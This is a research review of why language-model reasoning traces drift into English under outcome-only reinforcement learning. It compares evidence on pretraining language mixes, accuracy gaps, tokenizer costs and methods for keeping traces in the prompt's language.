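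The two-language model of reinforcement learning combines both quantities. Without the learning rate, its formula for the time until English takes over becomes:

$$w = \frac{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}{a_{\text{English}}-a_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of English words before training, and the two $a$ terms are the accuracies, as fractions, on the English and translated problems. Park and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation but do not make it themselves. The table lists the 15 runs in order of $w$, a unitless relative waiting time.

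| Run | English words before | Accuracy gap (points) | $w$ | Target-language share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Japanese | 16.9% | 63.6 | 2.5 | 2.3% |
| OLMo, Thai | 9.5% | 68.3 | 3.3 | 1.4% |
| OLMo, Ukrainian | 6.0% | 63.4 | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| OLMo, Korean | 5.2% | 64.2 | 4.5 | 14.3% |
| OLMo, Chinese | 7.1% | 45.3 | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 9.4% | 37.3 | 6.1 | 8.3% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 16.0% | 26.3 | 6.3 | 0.3% |
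| Llama, Korean | 7.6% | 33.3 | 7.5 | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 1.5% | 38.3 | 10.9 | 95.8% |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.2% | 35.2 | 12.5 | 94.3% |
| Llama, Thai | 6.1% | 21.8 | 12.5 | 84.1% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 0.7% | 39.1 | 12.7 | 99.3% |
| Llama, Chinese | 8.8% | 18.1 | 12.9 | 94.1% |
| Llama, Japanese | 2.8% | 24.1 | 14.7 | 96.4% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 7.9% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 92.9% |

The seven runs that collapsed have the seven lowest values. On this reading, the Thai and Ukrainian results are no longer puzzling. Qwen had a large accuracy gap in both languages but almost no English in its Ukrainian traces, while Llama had a wider gap and much more English in Ukrainian than in Thai. Among the stable runs, Llama's Korean run was closest to the dividing line and lost the most target language on MATH500 (17.8 points).

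This pattern was found after the fact in 15 runs, and the inputs are rough. The formula requires the share of traces written in English, but the available data are for the share of English words, which includes headings such as "Step 1" and algorithm names. The accuracy gap is between English problems and translated ones, so it also reflects how well the model understands the question.

Llama's Ukrainian share before training, one of the most important inputs, is also uncertain. A second table in the same paper implies that it was 97.9%, not 82.9%. If so, English made up at most about 2% of the words, $w$ would be near 15, and the run would be a clear exception. The lower figure is more plausible because it and the reported English share add up to about 100%.

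The formula also predicts the order of the runs much better than their timing. If Llama's traces took up to 250 steps to switch away from Ukrainian, Qwen's should have switched away from Korean within about 500, but they were still 94.0% Korean after 2,000. A slower version of the update, in which a rare language's share takes much longer to grow, still separates the two groups and predicts that Qwen would take about eight times as long as Llama instead of twice as long, which fits the Korean run better.

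If the pattern is real, it doesn't favour the prevalence account over the accuracy account, because a mostly English corpus would probably increase both the amount of English at the start and the accuracy gap.

### Harder problems

Qwen's Korean traces did collapse when Park and colleagues added about 7,000 harder problems to the training data, translated from the SimpleRL-Zoo mathematics collection, and trained for the same 2,000 steps.

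| Training problems | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K Korean share | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 Korean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean GSM8K | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| Korean GSM8K and harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because the model, its pretraining and the prompt language all stayed the same. The share of Korean in a corpus cannot by itself determine whether a model keeps reasoning in Korean. The harder set also added variety, so a control with 7,000 more easy problems would have been useful.

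Park and colleagues think that difficulty widens the gap between English and Korean reasoning, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Before training, Qwen scored 35.2 points higher in English than in Korean on GSM8K but only 28.0 points higher on the harder MATH500. The ratio of English to Korean accuracy did increase, from 1.9 on GSM8K to 2.4 on MATH500. The MATH500 traces also started with twice the share of English words, 2.4% against 1.2%, so there was more English for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

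The drift carried over to other subjects. On Korean questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, the model trained on harder problems wrote 23.4% Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on GSM8K alone. The model trained on harder problems answered 33.4% of the questions correctly, and the other answered 31.5%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so these results are much clearer evidence of the change in language than of any benefit from it.

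Harder problems did not cause collapse when the model learned from worked solutions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on Korean translations of solutions to the same two sets, and its traces stayed 96.8% Korean on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH500. Accuracy on MATH500 was only 30.9%, compared with 46.7% from reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found a similar contrast for a different kind of drift, toward strange or ungrammatical wording. They consider it unclear whether mixing languages counts as this kind of drift. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced more of this wording than fine-tuning did on new tasks that the base model could not already do. They also prove that fine-tuning limits how far a model can move from human language, while a reward for the answer alone sets no limit. The proof does not show that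 traces will change language, or which language they would change into.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

Park and colleagues tried several ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. One was to change how the model samples tokens. The top-p setting restricts each choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given probability, so a value of 0.8 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 20% of the probability. A lower temperature makes probable tokens even more probable. Other runs used problems in more languages, rewarded Ukrainian words, or discarded traces with at least 50% English words and sampled replacements.

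| Change to the training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Top-p of 0.8 instead of 1.0 | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Top-p of 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% |
| Temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Korean problems added | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5% | 79.6% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus for at least 50% Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
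| Mostly English traces discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |

The sampling results are especially useful for choosing between explanations because the collapse disappeared under narrower sampling, even though the model and its training data did not change and no reward favoured Ukrainian. Narrower sampling probably excluded English openings, so training had no English traces to reinforce.

The first words of a trace probably have the most influence on its language. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, a GRPO-trained model reached 100% language consistency in ten languages, though not in Swahili, when each trace began with a word in the target language, such as "D'accord," for French. But narrower sampling also reduces all other kinds of exploration, so it may have prevented the collapse partly by slowing learning.

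Every method that worked produced similar results, with roughly 80% to 88% Ukrainian and 62% to 66% accuracy. This suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from giving up English rather than from side effects of the individual methods. Llama started at 53.8%, so it gained 8 to 12 points while still reasoning in Ukrainian, and reasoning in English added another 5 to 9. Accuracy fell more on MATH500, where the sampling changes lowered it by 10 to 12 points.

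Sullivan and Koller give a general proof that limiting drift also limits the highest attainable reward. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the traces, and they acknowledge that the whole difference can come from the answers. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model has to change the language of its traces to reach the highest reward.

It is unclear why four languages prevented the collapse when two did not. If the number of steps was fixed, Ukrainian made up a smaller part of the training, and the collapse may only have been delayed. The successful mix included English problems, so exposure to English during reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to push Ukrainian traces toward English.

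### Chinese as an exception

*Think Natively* provides a comparison with models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on traces in five languages (Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai), then trained it with GRPO on problems in the same languages. In the ablation, which removes one component at a time, they removed the reward for staying in the prompt's language.

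Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model stayed entirely in the prompt's language in 49.8% of its responses to French problems and 54.3% of its responses to Portuguese problems. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy, both rates fell to exactly 0%. The rate was also 0% for the other three training languages and for Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese, which were not in the training set. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 23.5% to 50.0%.

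In *Think Natively*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with accuracy as the only reward stayed in Chinese for 55.2% of Chinese prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter version did so for 85.9%. Chinese is therefore an exception to the paper's description of a model trained without the language reward as answering every question in English. Chinese was not in the training set either, so training on Chinese problems can't explain why the Chinese responses persisted when the Spanish ones did not.

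This fits the prevalence account well, because Qwen's models were presumably trained on far more Chinese than Spanish. It fits the accuracy account about as well, because before reinforcement learning the smaller model solved 39.7% of the problems in Chinese and 46.3% in English, but only 23.5% in Spanish. R1's traces could also have strengthened Chinese.

With a weak language reward, worth a ninth as much as a correct answer, the smaller model still abandoned all eight languages. The larger one stayed in Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai for at least 90% of prompts but never stayed in Korean. After the initial fine-tuning, only 0.64% of its responses to Korean prompts had been entirely in Korean, so there may have been too few Korean responses for the reward to reinforce.

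### Changing the language of the training problems

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on problems in different languages, using translated GSM8K and a second mathematics set. It then measured how often the model's responses to MATH500 problems stayed in the prompt's language.

| Training | Chinese prompts | German prompts |
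|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| GRPO on English problems | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| GRPO on Chinese problems | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO on German problems | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Chinese solutions | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning on German solutions | 85.5% | 99.1% |

Training on Chinese problems eliminated Chinese reasoning, while training on English problems left it almost unchanged. This makes sense if reinforcement learning changes the reasoning language by comparing the rewards of both languages on the same prompt. The model sometimes tries English on Chinese problems, but it answers English problems in English 99.4% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to compare. If reinforcement learning simply strengthened a general preference for English, training on English problems should also have reduced Chinese reasoning. After training on Chinese problems, the habit of reasoning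 in English also spreads to German, which that training did not include.

One published trace from the model trained on German is in English except for words copied from the question, as in "Calculate the revenue from Kekse" (cookies).

Attempts to restore the prompt's language support the accuracy account. An instruction to stay in that language brought the model trained on Chinese back to 99.6% consistency on Chinese prompts, but its average accuracy across six languages fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. The same kind of instruction had no effect on the German traces of the model trained on German, and its accuracy hardly changed (61.4% to 60.5%). Adding a language reward restored German, but accuracy fell to 52.0%. Part of that drop may come from the reward itself, which weighted language and correctness equally.

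The result for Chinese differs from the one in Park and colleagues' experiment, where a smaller, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model stayed at 92.9% Chinese. The two studies used different versions of the model and different problems. Since harder problems made the smaller model abandon Korean, the second mathematics set may explain the difference.

### Results that depend on the benchmark and the model

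The amount of drift can depend on the test, even for one trained model. In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on problems in ten languages, including English. They counted an answer as successful only if it was correct and the whole response was in the prompt's language.

On MMATH, a benchmark of translated competition and MATH500 problems, success on Chinese prompts fell from 21.0% to 0.7%, while success on English prompts rose from 28.2% to 30.9%. On PolyMath, Chinese barely changed (15.3% to 15.8%), but Thai (12.7% to 1.4%) and Bengali (11.8% to 4.5%) fell sharply.

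Results on the two benchmarks already differed before training. When given problems in French, the original model answered 0.2% of MMATH problems correctly in French and 24.1% correctly in any language. On PolyMath, the figures were 15.2% and 15.4%. The model therefore left French on almost every MMATH problem it solved, but on almost none of the PolyMath problems it solved. The instructions that accompany the questions may explain this difference, but French's share of the pretraining text can't, because both results come from the same model. The ten-language mix also shows that adding English and several other languages doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

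At the other extreme, *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports almost no drift. Removing the language reward from training on English problems and their Russian translations raised the rate of responses in the wrong language from 0.20% to only 1.24%. Average accuracy fell from 57.9% to 56.6%, so the language reward did not appear to lower accuracy here.

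Some models keep reasoning in the prompt's language even when training rewards them for switching. Dobler and colleagues gave correct answers a bonus, worth half the reward for correctness, if the trace was in English. For a few training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and Google's gemma-3-1b-it continued to reason in the prompt's language, although they had already used English in a non-negligible share of their traces. In the languages where the bonus did lead these models to switch to English, it improved their benchmark results. The two-language model would predict a switch in all of these runs, and Dobler and colleagues do not explain why some did not switch.

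## Experiments that change the pretraining text

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of the prevalence account, for Chinese and English or any other pair. Such a test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different mixes of two languages, apply the same outcome-only reinforcement learning to each, and measure the language of their traces. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* covers the last two steps, but it compares finished models that differ in much more than their pretraining text.

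Other experiments change the pretraining text but don't measure the language of reasoning traces. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) lists several that added mixed-language text, and reports their effects on translation, comprehension and transfer between languages. Shao and colleagues found that translation scores fell by 56% without bilingual documents. The survey attributes this fall to the loss of parallel translations, not to the loss of text that switches between languages.

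### What a direct test would need

The simplest experiment would pretrain three models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens: one on 80% English and 20% Chinese, one on equal amounts, and one on 20% English and 80% Chinese. Each model would then go through reinforcement learning on the same problems in both languages, with a reward only for correct answers. If the first model drifted into English and the last into Chinese, the pretraining text would have to be a cause. If all three drifted into English, the explanation would have to be something they share.

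All three models need the same tokenizer, because one built from a mostly Chinese corpus would also encode Chinese in fewer tokens. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* avoids this problem by building one tokenizer per language pair from equal amounts of each language and using it in all the runs for that pair. For English and Arabic, it also keeps the subject matter similar by using English educational web pages and Arabic machine translations of other pages from the same collection.

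It is harder to change a language's share of the training text without also changing how well the model works in that language. The same team inserted invented facts into the training text, such as the existence of a company selling silver-plated bicycles. They then measured how much training on a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of the benefit from training on it in the language of the question. The figure was 0.9% for a small English–Arabic model and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. If mathematical skill is confined to one language to roughly the same degree, a model trained on 80% English will both favor English and solve more problems in it, so the prevalence and accuracy accounts would predict the same drift.

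An experiment could separate the two accounts by pretraining on more English math solutions than Chinese ones, with errors in a known fraction of the English ones. Reasoning traces would then drift into English if frequency drives the drift, and into Chinese if accuracy does. The amount of mathematics in each language should also vary independently of the amount of other text.

The team's most useful idea for this purpose is to train a model on two copies of English that share no tokens. To the model, "cat" in one copy and "cat" in the other are unrelated symbols, but the copies have the same grammar and need the same number of tokens. If one copy made up 80% of the corpus and traces drifted into it, the drift could not be due to token count or to any natural advantage of one language. The team used copies of equal size and tested only factual knowledge, which did not transfer between them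 at all.

These experiments could also check which languages the models write in before reinforcement learning. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had models generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, whose developer had published the share of each language in its corpus. The ranking of languages in the output correlated with the ranking in the corpus at 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the fine-tuned versions, the correlations were lower, at 0.62 and 0.60. Without a prompt, a base model roughly follows its corpus, as the prevalence account would suggest. Reasoning traces always follow a prompt, however, and the prompt may influence their language much more than the corpus does.

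Comparing accuracy across pretraining mixes would need several training runs per mix, because accuracy can vary with the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model on Greek reasoning examples with three random seeds, and average accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. The median trace was entirely Greek in all three runs, so trace language may be much more stable than accuracy, at least under fine-tuning.

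### Adding Japanese text

The 2026 attempt to train Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese comes closest to changing the language mix and then applying reinforcement learning. It started from Qwen3 Swallow 8B, a model that researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology had trained further on new text. Nearly half of that text came from Japanese web pages, according to the Swallow team's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026). The rest included English, mathematics, code, translations and examples with reasoning traces. The team's model card, *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026), lists a total of 209.7 billion tokens. That equals about 0.6% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's original corpus, although the new text came later in training.

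The added text alone did not make the model reason in Japanese. Measured with the logit lens, the preference for Japanese tokens in Swallow's last layer was between 0.00 and 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, across four sets of questions, one of which was in Japanese. After the short fine-tuning on translated traces and two rounds of GRPO, first permissive, then strict, the value was close to 1.0 on all four sets, and every trace was in Japanese, even for English questions.

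The language reward therefore caused most of the visible change. The team also saw the model revert toward English during the work, and concluded that a language so different from English needs persistent pressure to stay in the traces. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the prevalence account, under which about 100 billion tokens of recent Japanese text should have produced at least some lasting lean toward Japanese. The reasoning examples in the added text may have counteracted such a lean, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models generated many of them, and Kang and colleagues found that English dominates the traces of gpt-oss-20b.

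At best, the finished Japanese-reasoning model matched strong English-reasoning models, as it did on several benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. It did worse than the baseline models on tests of Japanese culture, where Japanese reasoning might have been expected to help. The reward also penalised outputs longer than 4,096 tokens, so shorter traces, rather than Japanese itself, may explain some of the weaker results. On one biology question that both models got right, the Japanese trace had 1,646 characters and the original Qwen3-8B's English trace had 11,963. Japanese text carries more meaning per character, but probably not enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

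The comparison without extra Japanese text is the study's most direct evidence on pretraining, but it has a serious flaw. Qwen3-8B had no Japanese reasoning for the same reward to strengthen, which suggests that the extra text was necessary. But the Swallow team started from Qwen3-8B-Base, whereas Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B further by distilling larger Qwen3 models into it. The two starting points therefore differ in later training as well as in Japanese text.

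The later training may well have caused the failure. Among the non-English languages that Dobler and colleagues trained on, only Chinese, German and Russian were still common enough in the finished Qwen3-8B's traces for a language reward to work, though Japanese was common enough in the base model's traces. Where they applied such a reward, with no extra pretraining, an average of 94.9% of traces across models and languages used the training language. A better control for the Japanese study would apply its fine-tuning and reward directly to Qwen3-8B-Base.

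Experiments with Greek provide further evidence that extra pretraining is not always necessary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no Greek in 1,000 traces from the original models, but after fine-tuning on Greek examples, about 98% of traces were in the question's language. After one of the models was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy, the figure was still 98.2%.

Even a clean comparison using continued pretraining would only partly substitute for changing the original mix. Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese cultural questions rise with the compute used to train on Japanese text, at about the same rate whether a model is trained on that text from the start or later. Scores on Japanese versions of general benchmarks, including school mathematics, track total training compute across all languages. Continued pretraining may therefore be a fair substitute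 for studying what a model knows, but neither finding covers the language of its reasoning traces.

### More mathematics in English and Chinese

Adding pretraining text in a language can coincide with worse reasoning in that language. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the same model further trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. They fine-tuned both models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces, then tested them on translated MATH500 problems, making them reason either in English or in the language of the problem.

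| Problem and reasoning language | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English problem, English reasoning | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Chinese problem, English reasoning | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Chinese problem, Chinese reasoning | 76.2% | 39.8% |
| French problem, English reasoning | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| French problem, French reasoning | 67.2% | 21.2% |
| Japanese problem, Japanese reasoning | 33.4% | 21.6% |

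The extra mathematics lowered accuracy on Chinese problems by 36.4 percentage points when the model reasoned in Chinese. Accuracy rose slightly when it reasoned in English, so the model could evidently still interpret the problems. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy with Chinese reasoning also fell, from 21.3% to 9.3%.

One explanation is that the added mathematics was mostly English, though Qwen describes it as English and Chinese without giving the proportions. That would make this a larger version of the DeepSeekMath experiment, in which training on a mainly English corpus nearly eliminated a small model's ability to solve Chinese problems. The fine-tuning may also have contributed, since all 20,000 traces were in English and the mathematics model may have specialised on them more than the other model did. Fine-tuning a second pair of models on Chinese traces would show whether Chinese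 reasoning was lost in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

The loss therefore doesn't show that more Chinese text harms Chinese reasoning, only that a larger absolute amount doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Takase and Honda report a similar case, in which a Japanese company trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct further on Japanese text. The model's score on English school mathematics rose from 87.2% to 90.8%, but its score on the Japanese versions fell from 76.0% to 32.8%. Other Japanese models improved on the same test, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe.

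Qwen3-8B-Base's results also fit poorly with a simple link between the amount of pretraining text in a language and reasoning ability in that language. After the same English fine-tuning, the model solved 70.6% of the Chinese problems when reasoning in Chinese, 89.2% of the French problems in French, and 77.4% of the Thai problems in Thai. Its pretraining corpus almost certainly contains much more Chinese than Thai.

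Barua and colleagues imposed the language of reasoning and measured accuracy, so their results don't directly show which language the models would have drifted into. On Chinese problems, the advantage of English reasoning grew from 13.4 points to 51.6. In the two-language model of reinforcement learning, the time until English takes over is inversely proportional to this gap, so the mathematics model should switch from Chinese to English about four times as fast if both models start with the same amount of English. An experimenter could test this prediction by applying outcome-only reinforcement learning to both models with Chinese problems.

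### Models trained from scratch on known mixtures

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, had the control over pretraining that the other studies lack, but the mixtures contained different formats of solution instead of different languages. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Nearly all the corpora included general mathematical documents, and most combined two or three of these sets of problems with worked solutions:

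- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions in the form of a Python function.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also solved in Python but with different tags around the code.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems solved in ordinary prose.

Because the sets differed in layout, the team could tell which one an answer imitated. They then used outcome-only reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. Most runs used PPO, which predates GRPO. In the main experiment, a small model pretrained on all three sets came to produce almost only TinyGSM-style answers within one pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

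The table compares the winning format with the format with the most worked solutions in the corpus, counting repeated passes. The counts follow from the sizes of the sets and exclude the general mathematical documents.

| Model size | Worked solutions in the corpus | Most numerous | Format after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
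| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | All three | Prose | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose | Prose |
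| 1 billion | All three | Prose | Prose |

The most common format won in five of the eight runs, not much better than guessing. The winner changed with model size in all three mixtures tested at both sizes, so the corpus alone cannot determine the outcome.

The second and third rows nevertheless show that changing the pretraining text can reverse the result. With four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, the base model wrote 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM's format became dominant after PPO. With eight passes, the base model had a similar mix of formats and its TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant. The same reversal occurred with GRPO. After PPO, the eight-pass model was less accurate than the four-pass model, and Zhao and colleagues consider this a failure of reinforcement learning.

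In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining became dominant during reinforcement learning. But the larger model pretrained on all three datasets moved to prose, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The two-language model would have predicted the opposite because it assumes fixed success rates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, initial success rates are a poor guide to which format will dominate, and a base model's accuracy in Chinese and English may not show which language reinforcement learning can improve more.

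The strength of the effect also depends on the training method. With PPO, a small model switched to the TinyGSM format, but a tenfold stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some prose answers with little loss of accuracy. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on correct answers produced only a mild shift toward one format.

### How far formats stand in for languages

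A model can solve the same problem in Python or prose, much as it can in Chinese or English. But Python has an advantage over any human language, because the computer runs the code and does the arithmetic. The sets of solutions also came from three different models, so they differ in quality as well as format. The problems were all in English and didn't favour any one format, whereas a Chinese question strongly encourages Chinese. A trace can also switch languages mid-sentence, but a solution that starts as a Python function usually stays one.

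Zhao and colleagues also varied the worked solutions, not the general text, so their results are more relevant to the language of the mathematics in a corpus than to the language of all its web pages. They suggest multilingual mixtures as a topic for future work.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on equal numbers of English and Chinese reasoning traces. The English traces led to correct answers on questions with one label and refusals on questions with another, and the Chinese traces did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label then favoured the language that earned the reward there, and performance on questions with the other label deteriorated. This confirms that a reward based only on outcomes can select a reasoning language without scoring language directly.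 But the difference in success was artificial, and the mix of languages came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

Their mathematical analysis is more relevant to pretraining, because it gives the starting share of a language an effect of its own. Let $w_i$ be the share of traces of type $i$, $r_i$ their success rate and $\bar R$ the average success rate. If training follows the plain gradient of expected reward, the score $\eta_i$ that determines the share of each type changes at the rate

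$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

If some other traces do worse, two equally accurate languages are both above average. The more common language has the larger $w_i$, so its score rises faster. Suppose that 60% of traces are in English, 20% are in Chinese and equally accurate, and 20% are less successful. By the time the less successful traces have fallen to 1%, English has about 90% and Chinese about 9%, so the ratio of English to Chinese has grown from three to one to about ten to one.

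Under the smoother update in the two-language model, the ratio would have stayed at three to one.

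## Whether models switch to save tokens

The pretraining text may also influence the language of traces through the tokenizer, because languages that are common in the text tend to need fewer tokens. Models might therefore switch languages to save tokens, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-R1 uses the fewest tokens when it reasons in languages such as Korean and Spanish, but traces drift mostly into English.

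### What token cost can mean

A "token-efficient" language might be one that needs few tokens for a given text, one in which a model writes short traces, or one in which it solves problems using few tokens overall. These measures can rank languages differently.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares token counts across languages using a parity ratio, $P_L$. This is the number of tokens in a set of sentences translated into language $L$, divided by the number in the English versions. A ratio of 2 means the language needs twice as many tokens as English.

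The length of a trace also depends on how much reasoning the model writes. If the reasoning in an average trace would take $C_L$ tokens in English, it takes about $P_L C_L$ tokens in language $L$. Dividing by the success rate $a_L$ gives the tokens per solved problem, including those spent on failed attempts:

$$K_L = \frac{P_L\, C_L}{a_L}$$

A model's reasoning traces are not always longer in a language that takes more tokens to write. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports that DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer needs 2.81 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. But when researchers told R1, which shares V3's base model, to reason in Hindi, its traces had 7.7% fewer tokens than its English ones. If that ratio held for mathematics, R1 would have written about a third as much reasoning in Hindi. The real reduction is probably smaller, because formulas take the same number of tokens in either language.

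### How tokenizers make some languages cheaper

Most tokenizers grow by merging frequent pairs of symbols. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the string "she_shakes_shoes", which starts as 16 single characters. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, so it becomes the token "sh". The next merges create "_sh" and "es", which leaves nine tokens. On a real corpus, merging continues until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, and most merges create strings from the languages common in that corpus.

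In a byte-level tokenizer, a Hindi letter and a Chinese character each start as three bytes. Common Chinese characters soon get their own tokens during training, but text in a script that is rare in the tokenizer's training data stays close to three tokens per character.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, measured how a language's share of the tokenizer's training text affects the number of tokens its sentences need. They built tokenizers with 32,000-token vocabularies from text in 101 languages, then built others after capping the amount of text per language. The cap cut the English share from 29.2% to 1.0%, and English sentences then needed about 19% more tokens. The combined share of Chinese, Japanese and Korean fell from 26.5% to 3.0%, and sentences in those languages needed 35% to 40% more. The cap also made the corpus smaller, but halving the text without changing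 the mix made little difference to token counts.

The number of tokens a language needs for the same content therefore does depend on the corpus, but it changes much more slowly than the language's share. The share isn't the only cause either. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers and finds that some languages need many more tokens than others even with equal amounts of training text. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before merging explain part of the difference.

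The table shows how many tokens three tokenizers need for translated sentences, relative to English, as measured by Churchill and Skiena.

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| Vietnamese | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.47 |
| Hindi | 1.59 | 2.56 | 4.83 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 5.85 | 5.89 |
| Telugu | 1.96 | 8.44 | 8.44 |

English needs the fewest tokens in every column, so on this measure the idea that models switch to save tokens correctly predicts drift into English. But the ratios are smaller for technical text. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mythbuster*, ran several tokenizers on 23 software bug reports in Chinese and English. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1.15 times as many tokens for the Chinese versions, whereas Churchill and Skiena measured a ratio of 1.89 for ordinary sentences with the same tokenizer. This is probably because code stays the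 same in translation, and formulas should have a similar effect in mathematical traces.

The ratio for Chinese bug reports was 1.025 with Qwen2's tokenizer and 0.923 with one from the Chinese GLM family, so English doesn't always take fewer tokens. The difference with Qwen2's tokenizer is so small that if models switched to save tokens, Qwen models would rarely switch between Chinese and English in either direction. But QwQ-32B-Preview switched on most Chinese MATH500 problems and almost no English ones.

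### R1 reasoning in eight languages

In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) tested whether models use the fewest tokens when they reason in English. They gave R1, QwQ-32B and the largest Qwen3 model problems written in English, taken from MATH500 and three sets of American competition problems. They told the models to reason in English or one of seven other languages, but always to answer in English. Each model attempted each problem 16 times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

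The table shows R1's results. The last column is R1's average trace length on AIME 2025, the hardest set, divided by its success rate.

| Reasoning language | Average tokens, all sets | Saving against English | Correct traces, AIME 2025 | Tokens per correct answer, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | – | 66% | 12,100 |
| Korean | 2,140 | 43.9% | 46% | 9,100 |
| Spanish | 2,677 | 29.9% | 55% | 9,200 |
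| Arabic | 2,738 | 28.2% | 53% | 9,400 |
| Chinese | 3,009 | 21.1% | 55% | 11,500 |
| Russian | 3,276 | 14.1% | 60% | 11,500 |
| Turkish | 3,498 | 8.3% | 50% | 10,800 |
| Hindi | 3,521 | 7.7% | 50% | 11,800 |

English was the most accurate language on AIME 2025 and also used the most tokens per correct answer. On AIME 2024, Russian, Turkish and Hindi used more tokens per correct answer than English, but Korean used by far the fewest. On MATH500, R1's success rate was 74% or 75% in every language, so shorter traces saved tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

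The accuracy columns in the original tables are easy to misread. Ahuja and colleagues label them as percentage changes from English, but a positive figure means a loss. The seven figures for AIME 2025 average 12.52%, which they describe in the text as a drop. The absolute scores confirm this. R1 solved 90% of problems in at least one of four attempts when it reasoned in English, and 83% when it reasoned in Korean. (Another table puts the English score at 87%, so differences of a few points are unreliable.)

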